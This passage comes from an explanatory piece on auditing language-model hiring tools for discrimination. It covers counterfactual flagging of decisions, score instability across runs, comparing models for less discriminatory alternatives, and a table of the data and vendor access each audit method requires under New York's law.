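The result is less impressive than it sounds, because "harmed" here means that the outcome changes under the method's own adjustment. The method therefore misses any bias that works through a detail not on the auditor's list. Barach acknowledges this limit, and found that correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not bring it to legal parity.

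The method would also need adapting for language models, which read free text and give unstable scores. In tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's scores for an unchanged CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 4.1 × √2 = 5.8, so a Δ of −6 could easily be chance. Averaging 16 runs of each version would reduce that figure to about 1.5, at 16 times the cost. A flag should lead to a fresh review by a person, since automatically adding points for race or sex could itself be disparate treatment.

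### Looking for a less discriminatory model

An employer can also compare models before choosing one. This matters in the last step of an adverse-impact case, where applicants may show that an equally effective alternative had less impact. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better software engineer 97% of the time and GPT-5 94%, but GPT-5 treated equally qualified groups more evenly. An employer might reasonably accept the small loss of accuracy, and a rejected applicant could argue that the employer should have chosen GPT-5 for that reason.

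An employer should compare models under the conditions in which it will use them. Pagan and colleagues tested how much the choice of letter-writing software affected the rankings produced by nine models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected when it received only cover letters, but the least affected when it also received CVs. An employer that planned to screen with both but tested only with cover letters would have rejected the most neutral model. An employer that compares many models should also retest the best one on new applications, to check that its result wasn't luck.

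All these methods depend on access that outsiders rarely have:

| Method | Data it needs | Who would have to grant access |
|---|---|---|
| Matched tests at each release | Test résumés, current instructions and job advertisements | The vendor, and employers that write their own instructions |
| Flagging single decisions | Real applications, scores, the cutoff and a list of revealing details | The employer and the vendor |
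| Validity tests | Job descriptions and constructed résumés; later, records of how hires performed | The vendor for the first two, the employer for the last |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | One set of applications scored by several models | The vendor |
| Comparison across employers | Every tool's decisions on the same applications | All major vendors, probably under orders from a regulator |

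Researchers can test the underlying models, as most of these studies did, but they cannot reproduce a vendor's instructions, filters and cutoffs. New York's law imposes no duties on vendors, so an employer that wants any of these tests has to negotiate for them in its contract with the vendor.
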